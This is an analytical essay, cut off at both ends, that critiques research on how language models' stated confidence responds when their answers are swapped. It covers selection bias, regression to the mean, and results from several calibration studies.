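|---|---|---|---|
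| Sharp fall | ΔTSLD far below zero | Overconfident collapse | Search for the circuit |
| Rise | ΔTSLD of +τ or more | Truth recognition | Excluded |
| Near zero | ΔTSLD close to zero | Noise | Excluded |

The paper reports neither a value for τ nor the number of answers in each group, so a reader can't tell whether the sharp fall is the usual response or a rare one.

They sorted the questions for a practical reason. Their search for the responsible components, which they call a circuit, averages each component's score over many examples. If the average included both rises and falls in confidence, the scores could cancel out and hide the components involved. They therefore searched using only the sharp-fall group, but later tested changes to the circuit on all the questions in each dataset.

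This is a sensible way to look for the cause of a fall, but it can't show that the truth tends to lower confidence. The average ΔTSLD in the sharp-fall group has to be negative, because Zhao and colleagues included only answers with a negative ΔTSLD. Similarly, a doctor who studied only patients who got worse after taking a drug might learn how the drug does harm, but not whether it usually does.

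The sorting also doesn't fully support the descriptions of the groups. A rise in confidence labeled "truth recognition" could instead come from familiarity. A near-zero change isn't necessarily noise, because a model could have good reasons to give the truth and its own mistake the same rating.

Zhao and colleagues also ran their search on the rise group, and none of the top ten components it found were in the top ten for the sharp-fall group. They take this as evidence that the original circuit is specific to the collapse in confidence and not a by-product of the sorting. That inference is reasonable if they ranked components by the absolute value of their scores. But if they ranked them from most positive to most negative, a component that moved confidence in both groups could be near the top of one list and the bottom of the other.

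### How selection can produce a fall by itself

Zhao and colleagues describe the sharp-fall group as cases in which the model was "initially confidently wrong". Choosing answers for their unusually high confidence creates a further problem, because their confidence tends to be closer to average when measured again, even if nothing has happened in between. This is called regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who found that very tall parents had children shorter than themselves on average. It warns that researchers without a comparison group can easily mistake regression to the mean for the effect of a programme.

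A small simulation shows how this could happen in truth injection. Imagine a model whose confidence has nothing to do with truth:

- Each question has a base level of 50, 70 or 90, all equally common.
- Each answer adds −20, 0 or +20, all equally likely, for some reason unrelated to truth, such as its wording.
- The model states the total as its confidence, up to a maximum of 99.

All the original answers are wrong. Replacing an answer doesn't change the base level but draws a new adjustment. Average confidence across all the questions is 68.8 both before and after the replacement, so the average change is zero.

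Now keep only the confidently wrong answers, those with a first reading of 90 or more. Three of the nine equally likely combinations qualify:

| Base level | First adjustment | First reading | Possible second readings | Average second reading | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | +20 | 90 | 50, 70, 90 | 70.0 | −20.0 |
| 90 | 0 | 90 | 70, 90, 99 | 86.3 | −3.7 |
| 90 | +20 | 99 | 70, 90, 99 | 86.3 | −12.7 |

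The average change is now −12.1. For the question with a base level of 70, the fall is entirely regression to the mean, because the original answer happened to get +20 and the replacement gets 0 on average. When the base level is 90 and the first adjustment is 0, the ceiling causes the whole fall, because the replacement can lower confidence by 20 but raise it by only 9. Both effects apply when the first reading is 99.

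The fall of 12.1 is the same for "politician", "lawyer" or any other replacement, because truth plays no part in this model. The raw change is therefore misleading, while the average correctness contrast is correctly zero. Medical researchers use a similar comparison in crossover trials, which give every participant both the treatment and the control. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* explains that regression to the mean should affect both conditions about equally.

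Sorting by the change itself distorts the results further. Each of the nine combinations has three possible second readings, which makes 27 equally likely outcomes. With a threshold of 15 points, the gold answer lowers confidence sharply in 8 of them, raises it in 8, and changes it less or not at all in 11. The average change is −26.1 among the sharp falls and +26.1 among the rises. The imaginary model therefore produces all three of Zhao and colleagues' groups, including one that looks like truth recognition, even though its confidence has no connection to the truth.

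Selecting questions by how the gold answer changed confidence biases even the correctness contrast. In the simulated sharp-fall group, the gold answer lowers confidence by 26.1 points on average, and a matched wrong answer lowers it by 12.0. The contrast is therefore −14.1, although its true value is zero, because the group contains only cases where the gold answer happened to lower confidence sharply. Experimenters should choose their questions before looking at the gold answer's effect.

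This doesn't prove that selection explains the drops in confidence Zhao and colleagues observed. The size of the selection effect in a real model depends on how much confidence varies from answer to answer for reasons unrelated to truth. A matched wrong answer can help measure that variation. *Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide for epidemiologists, notes that the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is larger and when researchers follow up only cases selected by their first value.

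A patient's blood pressure varies between readings, so doctors can take several before treatment and average them. A model's ratings can also vary when the experimenter samples its replies, and averaging them reduces that noise. In the tests by Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, repeated ratings for the same question had an average standard deviation between 0.021 and 0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1, with both extremes coming from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on different benchmarks. But TSLD comes from a single calculation that gives practically the same result every time, so averaging would barely change it. The lucky boost in the simulation depends on the original answer's text, so it would be there on every repetition and disappear only when the answer changed.

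The ceiling is easier to avoid than regression to the mean. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, which makes the ceiling a serious problem for their stated numbers. TSLD has no fixed maximum, so it can show a rise in confidence even when the stated number is already 99, but regression to the mean can still affect it.

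### Why the test also needs to replace correct answers

In truth injection, two things always happen together: the answer becomes correct, and it stops being the one the model chose. A second arm of the experiment can separate them by starting with questions the model got right and replacing its correct answers with plausible wrong ones. The answer again stops being the model's choice, but now it becomes wrong. The explanations predict different results across the two arms:

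| What confidence depends on | Wrong answer replaced with gold | Correct answer replaced with wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Rises | Falls |
| The question only | No change | No change |
| The model's preference for its first answer | Falls | Falls |
| Luck, after selecting high first readings | Falls | Falls |

If both effects are present, simple algebra can separate them. Let T be the number of points that an answer gains from being correct, and D the number of points lost through any replacement, including the effect of selection. The changes in the two arms are then:

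wrong to gold = T − D

correct to wrong = −T − D

T is half the difference between the two changes. If replacing wrong answers with gold ones changes confidence by −18 and replacing correct answers with wrong ones changes it by −22, T is (−18 + 22) ÷ 2 = 2 and D is 20. Confidence falls a lot in both arms, but truth accounts for only two points in each.

This calculation assumes that D is the same in both arms, which may not be true. Questions that a model gets right are easier on average, so its first readings may be closer to the ceiling, and it may have a stronger preference for its original answer. Comparing questions with similar first readings reduces the ceiling problem but doesn't correct for any difference in preference.

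The correctness contrast separates the effect of truth from the effect of switching answers, but truth injection applies it only to questions that the model got wrong, where the model may not know the gold answer. A contrast of zero could then mean that the model's confidence doesn't depend on correctness, or that the model couldn't tell "politician" from "lawyer". The second arm uses questions that the model got right, where ignorance is a less likely explanation because the model produced the correct answer itself. If its confidence stays at 95 when a false answer replaces a correct one, users get no warning of an error that the model could probably have detected.

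## Is it the truth of the injected answer that moves confidence?

In an appendix to their paper, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the truth of the injected answer moves confidence, and found that it mostly does not. They took wrong answers that Qwen2.5-3B had given to PopQA questions and replaced them with four kinds of text, two true and two false. Confidence fell by about the same amount with all four.

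### Four replacements for one wrong answer

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the replacement can change the answer's meaning, tokens and length as well as its truth, so they repeated their analysis with three alternatives to the gold answer. The table shows each alternative's mean ΔTSLD, which is the average change in the model's preference for high confidence numbers over low ones.

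| Replacement | Example for Henry Feilden | Mean ΔTSLD | Share of the gold answer's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answer | politician | −8.50 | 100% |
| Another correct wording | political leader | −8.24 | 97% |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 91% |
| Unrelated text of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 102% |

To test whether the exact wording mattered, the researchers replaced "politician" with "political leader", another answer that PopQA accepts. The fall hardly changed. If it had come from something peculiar to the token or tokens of "politician", it should have mostly disappeared.

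"Priest" is the most important case. The researchers sampled this false answer from the answers to other questions of the same type, so it is the right kind of answer for a question about someone's occupation. It lowered confidence 91% as much as the true answer, "politician", did. If the truth of "politician" had caused the fall, "priest" should have left confidence roughly unchanged.

"Board game" is about as long as the gold answer but makes no sense as an occupation. Zhao and colleagues use it to argue that length alone doesn't explain which parts of the model their search found. But it lowers confidence as the gold answer does, which we would expect if length were the cause, so this test can't rule length out. Doing so would take replacements of clearly different lengths, or ones as long as the original answer. The result does show that an answer can lower confidence this much without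 being true or plausible.

From the first and third rows, the correctness contrast is:

−8.50 − (−7.71) = −0.79

At face value, the correct answer lowered confidence slightly more than an incorrect one did. Probability ratios are exponential in logit differences, so the incorrect answer's ΔTSLD of −7.71 divides the ratio between the typical probability of a high number and that of a low number by e^7.71, or about 2,200. The correct answer divides it by a further 2.2. This second factor is much smaller than the first, and there are reasons to doubt even its direction.

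### What the model is confident in

Zhao and colleagues argue that the circuit they found sets stated confidence according to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct.

The result for "priest" supports the second half of that slogan, but the first half fits the experiment less well. After the replacement, "politician" is the answer the model has committed to. If the model were confident in any answer that appeared in its own turn, none of the four replacements would have lowered its confidence. It is more accurate to say that confidence was higher for the answer the model would give itself. The model can still favor "architect" after the edit because the question is still in its context and its knowledge of Feilden hasn't changed.

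Large falls in stated confidence after a change of answer are evidence that confidence depends on the answer, yet the paper's discussion section also calls the result consistent with evidence that confidence is largely independent of it. Confidence seems not to depend on whether the answer is true. If it really was independent of the answer for some of the wrong answers, those cases would have landed in the near-zero group, which Zhao and colleagues treated as noise and left out of their search.

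### An old claim next to a new result

The main text still says that the design "isolates the causal effect of answer correctness", which would make −8.50 the effect of the injected answer being correct. The data in the appendix contradict this, because a false replacement has nearly the same effect.

Zhao and colleagues first posted the paper in April 2026 and revised it in July. The revised paper's discussion section refers to the four-way comparison and describes the circuit as "correctness-insensitive". That passage cites another paper by its page numbers in a 2026 conference volume, so the researchers probably wrote or updated the passage after April. A late revision would explain why the older sentence is still in the paper, but the experiment could have been done before the revision.

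The control does little damage to the paper's main aim of finding the components that push confidence up and turning them down, because that doesn't require the lower-confidence prompt to contain a true answer. The control does matter for the name "truth injection", and for the description of rises in confidence as "truth recognition", which the revised paper keeps. Zhao and colleagues didn't report this control for the questions where confidence rose, so a plausible wrong answer might have raised it just as much.

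### Could the control have come out differently?

This control is informative only if it could have given a different result, and that depends on which questions went into each average. The main circuit search used only the sharp-fall group, and Zhao and colleagues describe the control as a repeat of this search with each of the four replacements. It is unclear from this description whether they sorted the questions again for each replacement or sorted them once using the gold answer and kept that group throughout.

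An invented model shows why this matters. Suppose it has given 100 wrong answers. The gold answer raises its TSLD by 8 on 80 of the questions and lowers it by 8 on the other 20. A plausible wrong answer does the reverse, lowering TSLD by 8 on 80 questions and raising it by 8 on 20. Assume also that a question's response to one replacement is unrelated to its response to the other. This model's confidence is strongly truth-sensitive, but the averages can hide that completely:

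| Questions in the average | Gold answer | Plausible wrong answer | Correctness contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | +4.8 | −4.8 | +9.6 |
| Sorted again for each replacement, falls only | −8.0 | −8.0 | 0.0 |
| Sorted once, by the gold answer, falls only | −8.0 | −4.8 | −3.2 |

Sorting the questions again for each replacement makes every mean negative by construction. It can also make the means equal, because each one covers only the questions on which that replacement did badly. Any difference between true and false answers would then appear only in the group sizes, for example 20 questions for the gold answer and 80 for the wrong one. Zhao and colleagues don't report group sizes, so four similar means could come from a model that responds to truth or from one that doesn't.

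If they sorted once by the gold answer, the comparison is more informative, but the selection exaggerates the gold answer's average fall relative to the others. The true contrast could be above −0.79, or even positive. The bias can't have been very large in that case, unless the model rated "board game" a much worse answer, because "board game" lowered confidence slightly more than the gold answer did even though the sorting didn't exaggerate its fall.

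Under either procedure, the control supports only the claim that, on questions where confidence fell sharply, a false replacement was enough to produce a fall of about the same size. It doesn't measure how sensitive confidence is to truth across all of the model's wrong answers. That would require averaging the change in confidence over every question and reporting how often confidence rose, fell or stayed the same with each replacement.

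### The same measurement with two results

The paper's next control uses the same model, dataset and kind of replacement, and it includes the original confidence prompt. The mean ΔTSLD with that prompt should therefore match the −8.50 for the gold answer, but it is −7.07.

The gap of 1.43 is bigger than both the difference between the true and the plausible wrong answer (0.79) and the difference between the highest and lowest of the four means (0.97). TSLD comes from a single calculation with practically no randomness, so rerunning the same questions with the same prompts should give the same average. The two controls probably used different questions, or some other part of the procedure changed. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

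There are no confidence intervals either. If, for example, the difference between the gold answer's effect and the wrong answer's effect had a standard deviation of 4 across questions, the 95% interval around −0.79 would be about ±0.78 with 100 questions, which only just excludes zero. With 1,000 questions it would be ±0.25, and the contrast would be clearly negative for that group. Without the number of questions or the spread, a reader can't tell which case is closer. A reader can reasonably say that all four replacements lowered confidence by a similar amount, but can't rank them.

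Zhao and colleagues also report the four-way comparison for only one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and one dataset, PopQA, although they ran their main experiment on Llama-3.2-3B too and repeated the circuit search on Qwen2.5-7B. MMLU would have been a convenient second dataset because each question comes with options already marked as wrong. Sampling wrong answers from other PopQA questions is less reliable. For example, a man can be both a politician and a priest, so a randomly chosen occupation will occasionally be true.

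### What the same substitutes do in other models

A larger experiment helps with several of these doubts. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. They put a chosen answer at the start of the model's reply, after the word "Guess:", and let the model write only the probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer was correct. They didn't sort the questions by how confidence had changed. Their plausible wrong answers were mistakes other models had made on the same question. They checked by hand the ones that looked close to the truth and removed 69 of 12,609 pairs in which the "wrong" answer was acceptable.

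On the remaining 12,540 pairs, these models gave the correct answer 0.056 more confidence than the plausible wrong one (95% interval 0.050 to 0.062), which is under six points on a 100-point scale. This small positive correctness contrast makes a contrast close to zero in Qwen2.5-3B believable, and it suggests that the negative sign of −0.79 may well not generalize.

The same experiment gives reason for caution about the "political leader" condition, in which a new wording made almost no difference. On TriviaQA, Kim and Kang supplied each correct answer in two forms: the dataset's main reference answer and the first item in its list of accepted alternatives. The main form got 0.114 more confidence on average, twice the overall advantage of a correct answer over a plausible wrong one. When they used the alternative as the correct answer, the advantage on TriviaQA became slightly negative,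 at −0.019. One likely reason is that the main form matched the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases, while the alternative did so in only 18%.

A small contrast can therefore change sign depending on which correct wording the dataset uses. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the other correct wording lowered TSLD by 0.26 less than the gold answer did, but by 0.53 more than the plausible wrong answer did. The contrast is negative with either correct wording, so wording alone isn't an obvious explanation for the sign there.

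The "board game" result is the strangest of the four in light of this larger test. Kim and Kang also supplied answers taken from unrelated questions, to check that confidence could drop at all. The models' confidence in these averaged 0.183, compared with 0.761 for plausible wrong answers. The two averages come from different questions, and the unrelated answers were used mostly on easier ones, but the gap is far too wide to dismiss. These models were much less confident in nonsense than in a reasonable mistake, while Qwen2.5-3B apparently wasn't.

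Perhaps a model with 3 billion parameters is worse at telling the two apart. The sorting could also be responsible. If the researchers chose a new group for each replacement, "board game" might have produced sharp falls on most questions and "priest" on fewer, while the averages within the two groups stayed similar. TSLD and the written number may also behave differently for odd answers, since they are only partly correlated. Knowing the number of questions in each group and the stated confidence for all four replacements would help decide between these explanations.

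### Asking for confidence in other words

The paper's wording control kept the gold answer as the replacement and changed only the confidence question. Across the four wordings, the mean ΔTSLD ranged from −3.35 to −10.63, a far wider spread than between true and false answers. The largest fall is 3.2 times the smallest, although the four questions would mean nearly the same thing to a person. All four results are negative, which is some evidence that the fall isn't specific to one prompt, though sorting the questions by their falls would also make them all negative.

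A single effect size therefore describes a model and a prompt together. If one study reported a ΔTSLD of −4 for one model and another reported −10 for a second model, the difference could come entirely from the wording of the question. The size of the fall also can't show how overconfident the model was, because TSLD has further to fall when the wording produces a strong initial preference for high numbers. Researchers should report TSLD before and after the replacement as well as the change.

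Other studies have found that stated confidence changes with the wording or format of the prompt, to differing degrees. Xia and colleagues scored its stability, which averaged 0.986 when they reworded the request for an answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence. PopQA had the lowest score of the four datasets for the second kind of change, at 0.895, and models with up to 32 billion parameters had more trouble than larger ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether confidence ratings would correlate at 0.60 or better across three prompt formats. It concludes that stated confidence varies with the format and can't be treated as a stable property of a model.

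Results for two larger models look more reassuring. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two wordings on 100 questions with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, both frontier models at the time. One prompt told the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1, and the other told it to give a confidence score in that range along with its answer. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, with and without web search.

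But a high correlation doesn't rule out a threefold spread in effect sizes. Suppose one wording gives ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for three answers, and another gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet moving from the first answer to the third lowers confidence by 0.6 with one wording and by only 0.2 with the other. Truth injection measures the difference between two ratings, which can change without affecting the correlation, because correlation depends only on the ratings' relative positions.

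Comparing a true and a false replacement under the same wording avoids part of this problem, since both readings then share the prompt, but the contrast may differ under another prompt. Zhao and colleagues report the four replacements under one wording and the four wordings with one replacement, so they give the contrast of −0.79 only for the original prompt, where it was 9% of the fall. If it stayed the same size under "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?", where the whole fall was 3.35, it would be 24%. Running all sixteen combinations on the same questions would show whether "priest" lowers confidence about as much as "politician" under every wording.

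## Do other answer-swapping experiments find the same?

Three other research groups have compared a model's confidence in different answers to the same question. All three found that stated confidence changes little when one believable answer replaces another. Only one also tried absurd answers, which lowered confidence a great deal. None of the groups sorted the questions by how confidence changed, so their averages avoid the main weakness of the averages in the truth injection study.

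### Up to thirty answers to one question

In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) tested whether stated confidence depends on the answer at all. They used two open models, Google's Gemma-2-9b-it and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each TriviaQA question, they had the model write up to 30 answers and removed the duplicates. For the multiple-choice datasets MMLU and LogiQA (a test of logical reasoning), they used the four options. They then paired each question with each of its answers and recorded the probability the model gave to every confidence level, such as the digits from 0 to 9.

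They compared these distributions using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD). Let P be the distribution after one answer, Q the distribution after another, and M the average of the two:

JSD = ½ Σ P(c) ln[P(c) ÷ M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) ln[Q(c) ÷ M(c)]

Both sums run over the confidence levels c. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2 (about 0.693) if they don't overlap.

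Most of the divergences were close to zero, with a long tail of larger ones. Seo and colleagues treat values up to 0.1 as similar and conclude that stated confidence is "nearly answer-independent".

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the pairs consist of two wrong answers. If a question has 30 different answers and one is correct, only 29 of the 435 possible pairs include the correct answer. An oracle that gave 9 to the correct answer and 0 to the rest would have a divergence of zero for the other 406 pairs, or 93%. With four options, it would have a divergence of zero for three of the six pairs. Perfectly truth-sensitive confidence would therefore also produce a peak at zero with some large values.

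The divergence also ignores the order of the confidence levels. These invented cases use the 0–9 scale, with 9 counting as 100%:

| Ratings of answer A | Ratings of answer B | Gap in mean confidence | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with probability 0.90, otherwise 0 | 9 with probability 0.55, otherwise 0 | 35 points | 0.08 |
| Always 9 | Always 8 | 11 points | 0.69 |

The 35-point gap would count as similar, while the 11-point gap would get the highest possible divergence. Reporting the difference in mean confidence as well would avoid this problem.

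The models' calibration scores do rule out the oracle. Before training, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56 for these two models on the three datasets. Question difficulty alone can push AUROC well above 0.5, so confidence seems to have varied little with either the correctness of the answer or the difficulty of the question. The simplest explanation is that the models gave high ratings to nearly everything.

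A masking test by Seo and colleagues supports this. They replaced the answer with an equal length of padding tokens, which are meaningless filler, and the untrained models still tended strongly to state high confidence. So these models don't need an answer to state high confidence, though the test doesn't rule out that a bad answer could lower it.

Seo and colleagues also traced the models' attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions in the text. The confidence rating was linked less strongly to the answer than to the question. This is consistent with the answer-swapping results, although attention weights are only indirect evidence of influence.

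### Training a model to tell the answers apart

Seo and colleagues then trained Gemma, Llama and a third model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to make their stated confidence depend more on the answer. They started with 4,000 TriviaQA questions and kept those that the model answered correctly. They paired each question with a correct answer and a wrong one sampled from the model, which left about 1,000 training examples for Gemma and Llama and 2,000 for Mistral.

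The training penalised three things. With μ for the mean confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalties are:

- **Similar distributions:** max(0, 0.6 − JSD)
- **Too small an advantage for the correct answer:** max(0, 1 − (μ correct − μ wrong))
- **Confidences that don't add up to one:** |1 − (μ correct + μ wrong)|

A fourth term trained the model to keep producing the correct answer. The second penalty makes the correctness contrast a training goal. This is needed because the divergence doesn't depend on whether correct or wrong answers get the higher confidence, so a model that gave 0 to every correct answer and 9 to every wrong one would satisfy the first penalty perfectly. Every question appears with both a right and a wrong answer, so the model can't reduce these penalties by learning which questions are hard.

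The training improved both scores for all three models, including on the two datasets it didn't use:

| Model | Dataset | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.169 | 0.104 | 0.562 | 0.770 |
| | MMLU | 0.269 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.692 |
| | LogiQA | 0.538 | 0.230 | 0.505 | 0.579 |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 0.328 | 0.145 | 0.516 | 0.747 |
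| | MMLU | 0.353 | 0.287 | 0.515 | 0.627 |
| | LogiQA | 0.518 | 0.356 | 0.521 | 0.593 |
| Gemma-2-9b | TriviaQA | 0.219 | 0.062 | 0.527 | 0.774 |
| | MMLU | 0.210 | 0.056 | 0.501 | 0.659 |
| | LogiQA | 0.391 | 0.119 | 0.509 | 0.578 |

Accuracy hardly changed in Gemma and rose slightly in Llama, so worse answers don't explain the better scores. After training, masking the answer also made confidence fall. Telling an untrained model to consider its own answer did much less than training, with AUROCs on TriviaQA between 0.528 and 0.597.

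Seo and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that ignoring the answer was the main cause of overconfidence, but training can help without reversing the original cause. ConfTuner, which trains confidence to match correctness without using pairs of answers, reached a higher AUROC on TriviaQA than their method did for Gemma (0.827) and Mistral (0.803), though a lower one for Llama (0.663). The results do show that models of this size can learn from about a thousand examples to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

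### Grouping answers by meaning

Xia and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 10 confidence methods and 11 models from 7 to 123 billion parameters. They used 1,000 test questions from each of four datasets and sampled ten answers to each question. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the answers into groups with the same meaning. They then calculated two scores:

stability = 1 − average standard deviation of confidence within the largest group

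sensitivity = average of |D(largest, smallest) − D(largest, largest)|

D is the mean absolute difference in confidence between an answer from one group and an answer from the other. Good confidence should be stable when only the wording of an answer changes and sensitive when the meaning changes. (Stability here is about rewording the answer. For rewording the prompt, they have a separate score called robustness.)

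Stated confidence was almost perfectly stable, with scores between 0.98 and 1.00 on each dataset. Its sensitivity averaged only 0.057, so a change of meaning altered the rating by about six points out of 100 more than a change of wording did. P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked about a proposed answer, had a sensitivity of 0.228. Its stability was still between 0.94 and 0.97, so random variation is unlikely to explain the difference in sensitivity.

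| Dataset | Sensitivity, stated confidence | Sensitivity, P(True) | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, question-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| PopQA | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Natural Questions | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| TriviaQA | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The last column is for a small classifier trained on the model's internal state at the end of the question, before any answer exists. Its sensitivity is therefore zero, like that of the question-only estimator in the simulation, but it had a higher AUROC than stated confidence on every dataset. The comparison isn't fair, because the classifier had training examples and stated confidence didn't, but it does show with real models that good ranking doesn't require using the answer.

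One of the study's examples shows that a model can score high on sensitivity without being truth-sensitive. Asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters sometimes answered "convex" and sometimes "concave". Its confidence was 1.00 in the wrong answer, "convex", and 0.00 in the right one, "concave". Its stability and sensitivity scores for this question were both a perfect 1.00.

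Xia and colleagues also checked whether confidence changes more when the two answers differ in correctness. The sensitivity of stated confidence was 0.084 when both answers were right or both were wrong, and 0.089 when one was right and the other wrong. The sensitivity of P(True) rose from 0.231 to 0.347. Stated confidence therefore changed about as much between two wrong answers as between a right and a wrong one. This resembles the result for "priest" and "politician" in the truth injection control, but it comes from many more models and from unsorted questions.

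### Correct answers against other models' mistakes

Kim and Kang provide the closest comparison to truth injection. As described above, they supplied an answer, let the model write only its confidence, and found that a correct answer got 0.056 more than another model's wrong answer to the same question. Their five models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. They also compared both supplied answers with the model's own mistake, which gives every quantity needed for the correctness contrast. These figures pool 9,359 cases in which a model had answered wrongly:

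| Change in the rated answer | Change in stated confidence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Own wrong answer → correct answer | −0.008 | −0.015 to −0.002 |
| Own wrong answer → another model's wrong answer | −0.044 | −0.050 to −0.037 |
| Correctness contrast | +0.036 | +0.029 to +0.042 |

The first row reports the replacement form of truth injection, without the sorting. On average, replacing a mistake with the correct answer lowered stated confidence by less than one point out of 100. Replacing it with the matched wrong answer lowered confidence by more than four points, so the contrast (the first change minus the second) is positive.

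Inserting an answer could by itself affect the model's confidence. Kim and Kang checked this by inserting the model's own answer, and about 97% of the confidence ratings stayed exactly the same.

The contrast seems to be larger when the model knows the answer. It averaged 0.056 across the full set of 12,540 pairs and 0.036 across the 9,359 cases above, so the remaining 3,181 pairs must have averaged about 0.11. Nearly all of these should be questions the model had answered correctly. Truth injection on wrong answers alone can therefore underestimate how much confidence depends on truth.

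The contrast also varied with the type of question. It was between 0.074 and 0.076 on TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA (a set of questions that invite common misconceptions), but only 0.022 on MMLU. In 412 pairs, the dataset also listed the other model's mistake as a wrong option, which leaves little doubt that it was false. The contrast for these pairs was 0.083, so correct answers mislabelled as wrong can't explain why the true answer's advantage is so small.

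The study's main claim has changed since its first version. In May 2026, under the title *Asking Is Not Enough*, Kim and Kang wrote in the abstract that plausible wrong answers receive "nearly the same confidence" as correct ones. The gap was 0.021 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.028) in three models. In the October revision, the gap is 0.056 in five models, and the two intervals don't overlap. The new results weaken the claim but don't overturn it, because the gap is still small compared with the drop of more than 0.50 for unrelated answers.

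Several things changed between the versions, so it is hard to say what raised the figure. Kim and Kang added two newer models and removed some answers that had been treated as wrong but were acceptable. The wording of the correct answer may also have affected the figure, because it could change the sign of the contrast on TriviaQA.

Another result almost disappeared in the revision. In the May version, when a model had answered correctly, it gave its own wording 0.055 more confidence than a differently worded correct answer. In the October version, the difference was 0.005, with an interval that includes zero.

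### Why one study finds almost no change and another a large one

Seo and colleagues found that confidence barely depends on the answer, while Zhao and colleagues found large drops in confidence when they replaced the answer. Both results can be true of the same model, even though they seem to conflict.

The most important difference is probably how the studies selected their cases. Zhao and colleagues ran their main circuit search on questions where the replacement had lowered confidence sharply. Seo and colleagues included every pair of answers, and their long tail of large divergences could contain the kind of case that Zhao and colleagues selected. In Kim and Kang's data, which were not filtered this way, inserting the truth produced an average change of only −0.008. However, an average near zero can include many sharp falls if rises offset them.

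The measures can disagree too, even about the same change. On PopQA, Qwen2.5-3B started with an average TSLD of 10.05, which is a very strong preference for high numbers. The average fall with the original prompt was 7.07, which would leave a TSLD of 2.98. To see what this does to probabilities, treat the high numbers as one option and the low numbers as another:

| | TSLD | Ratio of high to low | Probability of a high number |
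|---|---|---|---|
| Before the replacement | 10.05 | about 23,000 to 1 | 0.99996 |
| After the replacement | 2.98 | about 20 to 1 | 0.952 |

The JSD between these two distributions is only 0.017, well below the limit of 0.1. The same replacement would count as a huge fall in one study and as practically no change in the other. This simplified calculation ignores shifts among the high numbers, such as from 90 to 80, which would increase the divergence. But it shows why studies that report a change in logits should also report the change in stated confidence.

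The result also depends on which answers are swapped in. Seo and colleagues used either answers the model had written or multiple-choice options, so most were believable. In truth injection, the correct answer replaces a mistake, and the model may assign it a very low probability. In Kim and Kang's tests, unrelated answers got far less confidence than believable wrong ones. The claim that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer can therefore hold only for plausible answers.

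Differences between models are harder to judge. Zhao and colleagues used models with 3 billion parameters, about a third the size of those in the other study. Models of similar size can also behave very differently. On TriviaQA, rewording a correct answer changed confidence by 0.030 in Llama-3-8B and by 0.225 in Qwen3.5-9B. Seo and colleagues might have found larger divergences in a Qwen model.

The dataset is a less likely explanation. Zhao and colleagues ran their answer-substitution control on PopQA, but when Xia and colleagues tested PopQA, the sensitivity of stated confidence was 0.07, within the range they found on the other three datasets.

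An easy, direct check would be to run truth injection on all the questions that Qwen2.5-3B gets wrong and report ΔTSLD, JSD and the change in the stated number for each one. If selection is the main cause, the average fall should shrink considerably when every question is included. If the measure is the main cause, ΔTSLD should stay large while the stated number hardly changes.

### What happens in larger models

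Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence generally became more stable as models grew, but its sensitivity to changes of meaning showed no consistent trend with size. GPT-4o, the only closed model in their comparison, had a sensitivity of 0.109, nearly twice the average for all the models but less than half its score for P(True), 0.226. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current systems.

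For the May version of their study, Kim and Kang also supplied answers to one larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. Its average confidence was 0.799 for correct answers, 0.705 for plausible wrong ones and 0.071 for unrelated ones. The gap between the first two is 0.094, about twice the 0.049 gap in the smaller models. But the averages cover different sets of questions, and those with a plausible wrong answer tend to be harder, so some of the gap could come from difficulty. Results from one larger model are also not enough to establish a trend.

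Other studies of closed models compare confidence before and after answering. If the answer had no influence on confidence, the second rating should be no better than the first. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for closed and open models, with 1,800 samples in each subject area. Ratings given after answering were better calibrated and predicted correctness better in nearly all settings. The improvement was generally modest and was largest in mathematics. Working through a problem can reveal how hard it is, so even the improvement in mathematics may not come from the final answer.

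Larger models can also be more confident when the subject is well known. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared two predictors of self-rated confidence: how well known the person or thing in the question was, and whether the model had known the specific fact in an earlier test.

| Model | Correlation with fame | Correlation with knowing the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard | 0.384 | 0.387 |
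| DeepSeek V3 | 0.291 | 0.283 |
| GPT-4o | 0.312 | 0.211 |
| Gemini, standard | 0.234 | 0.132 |

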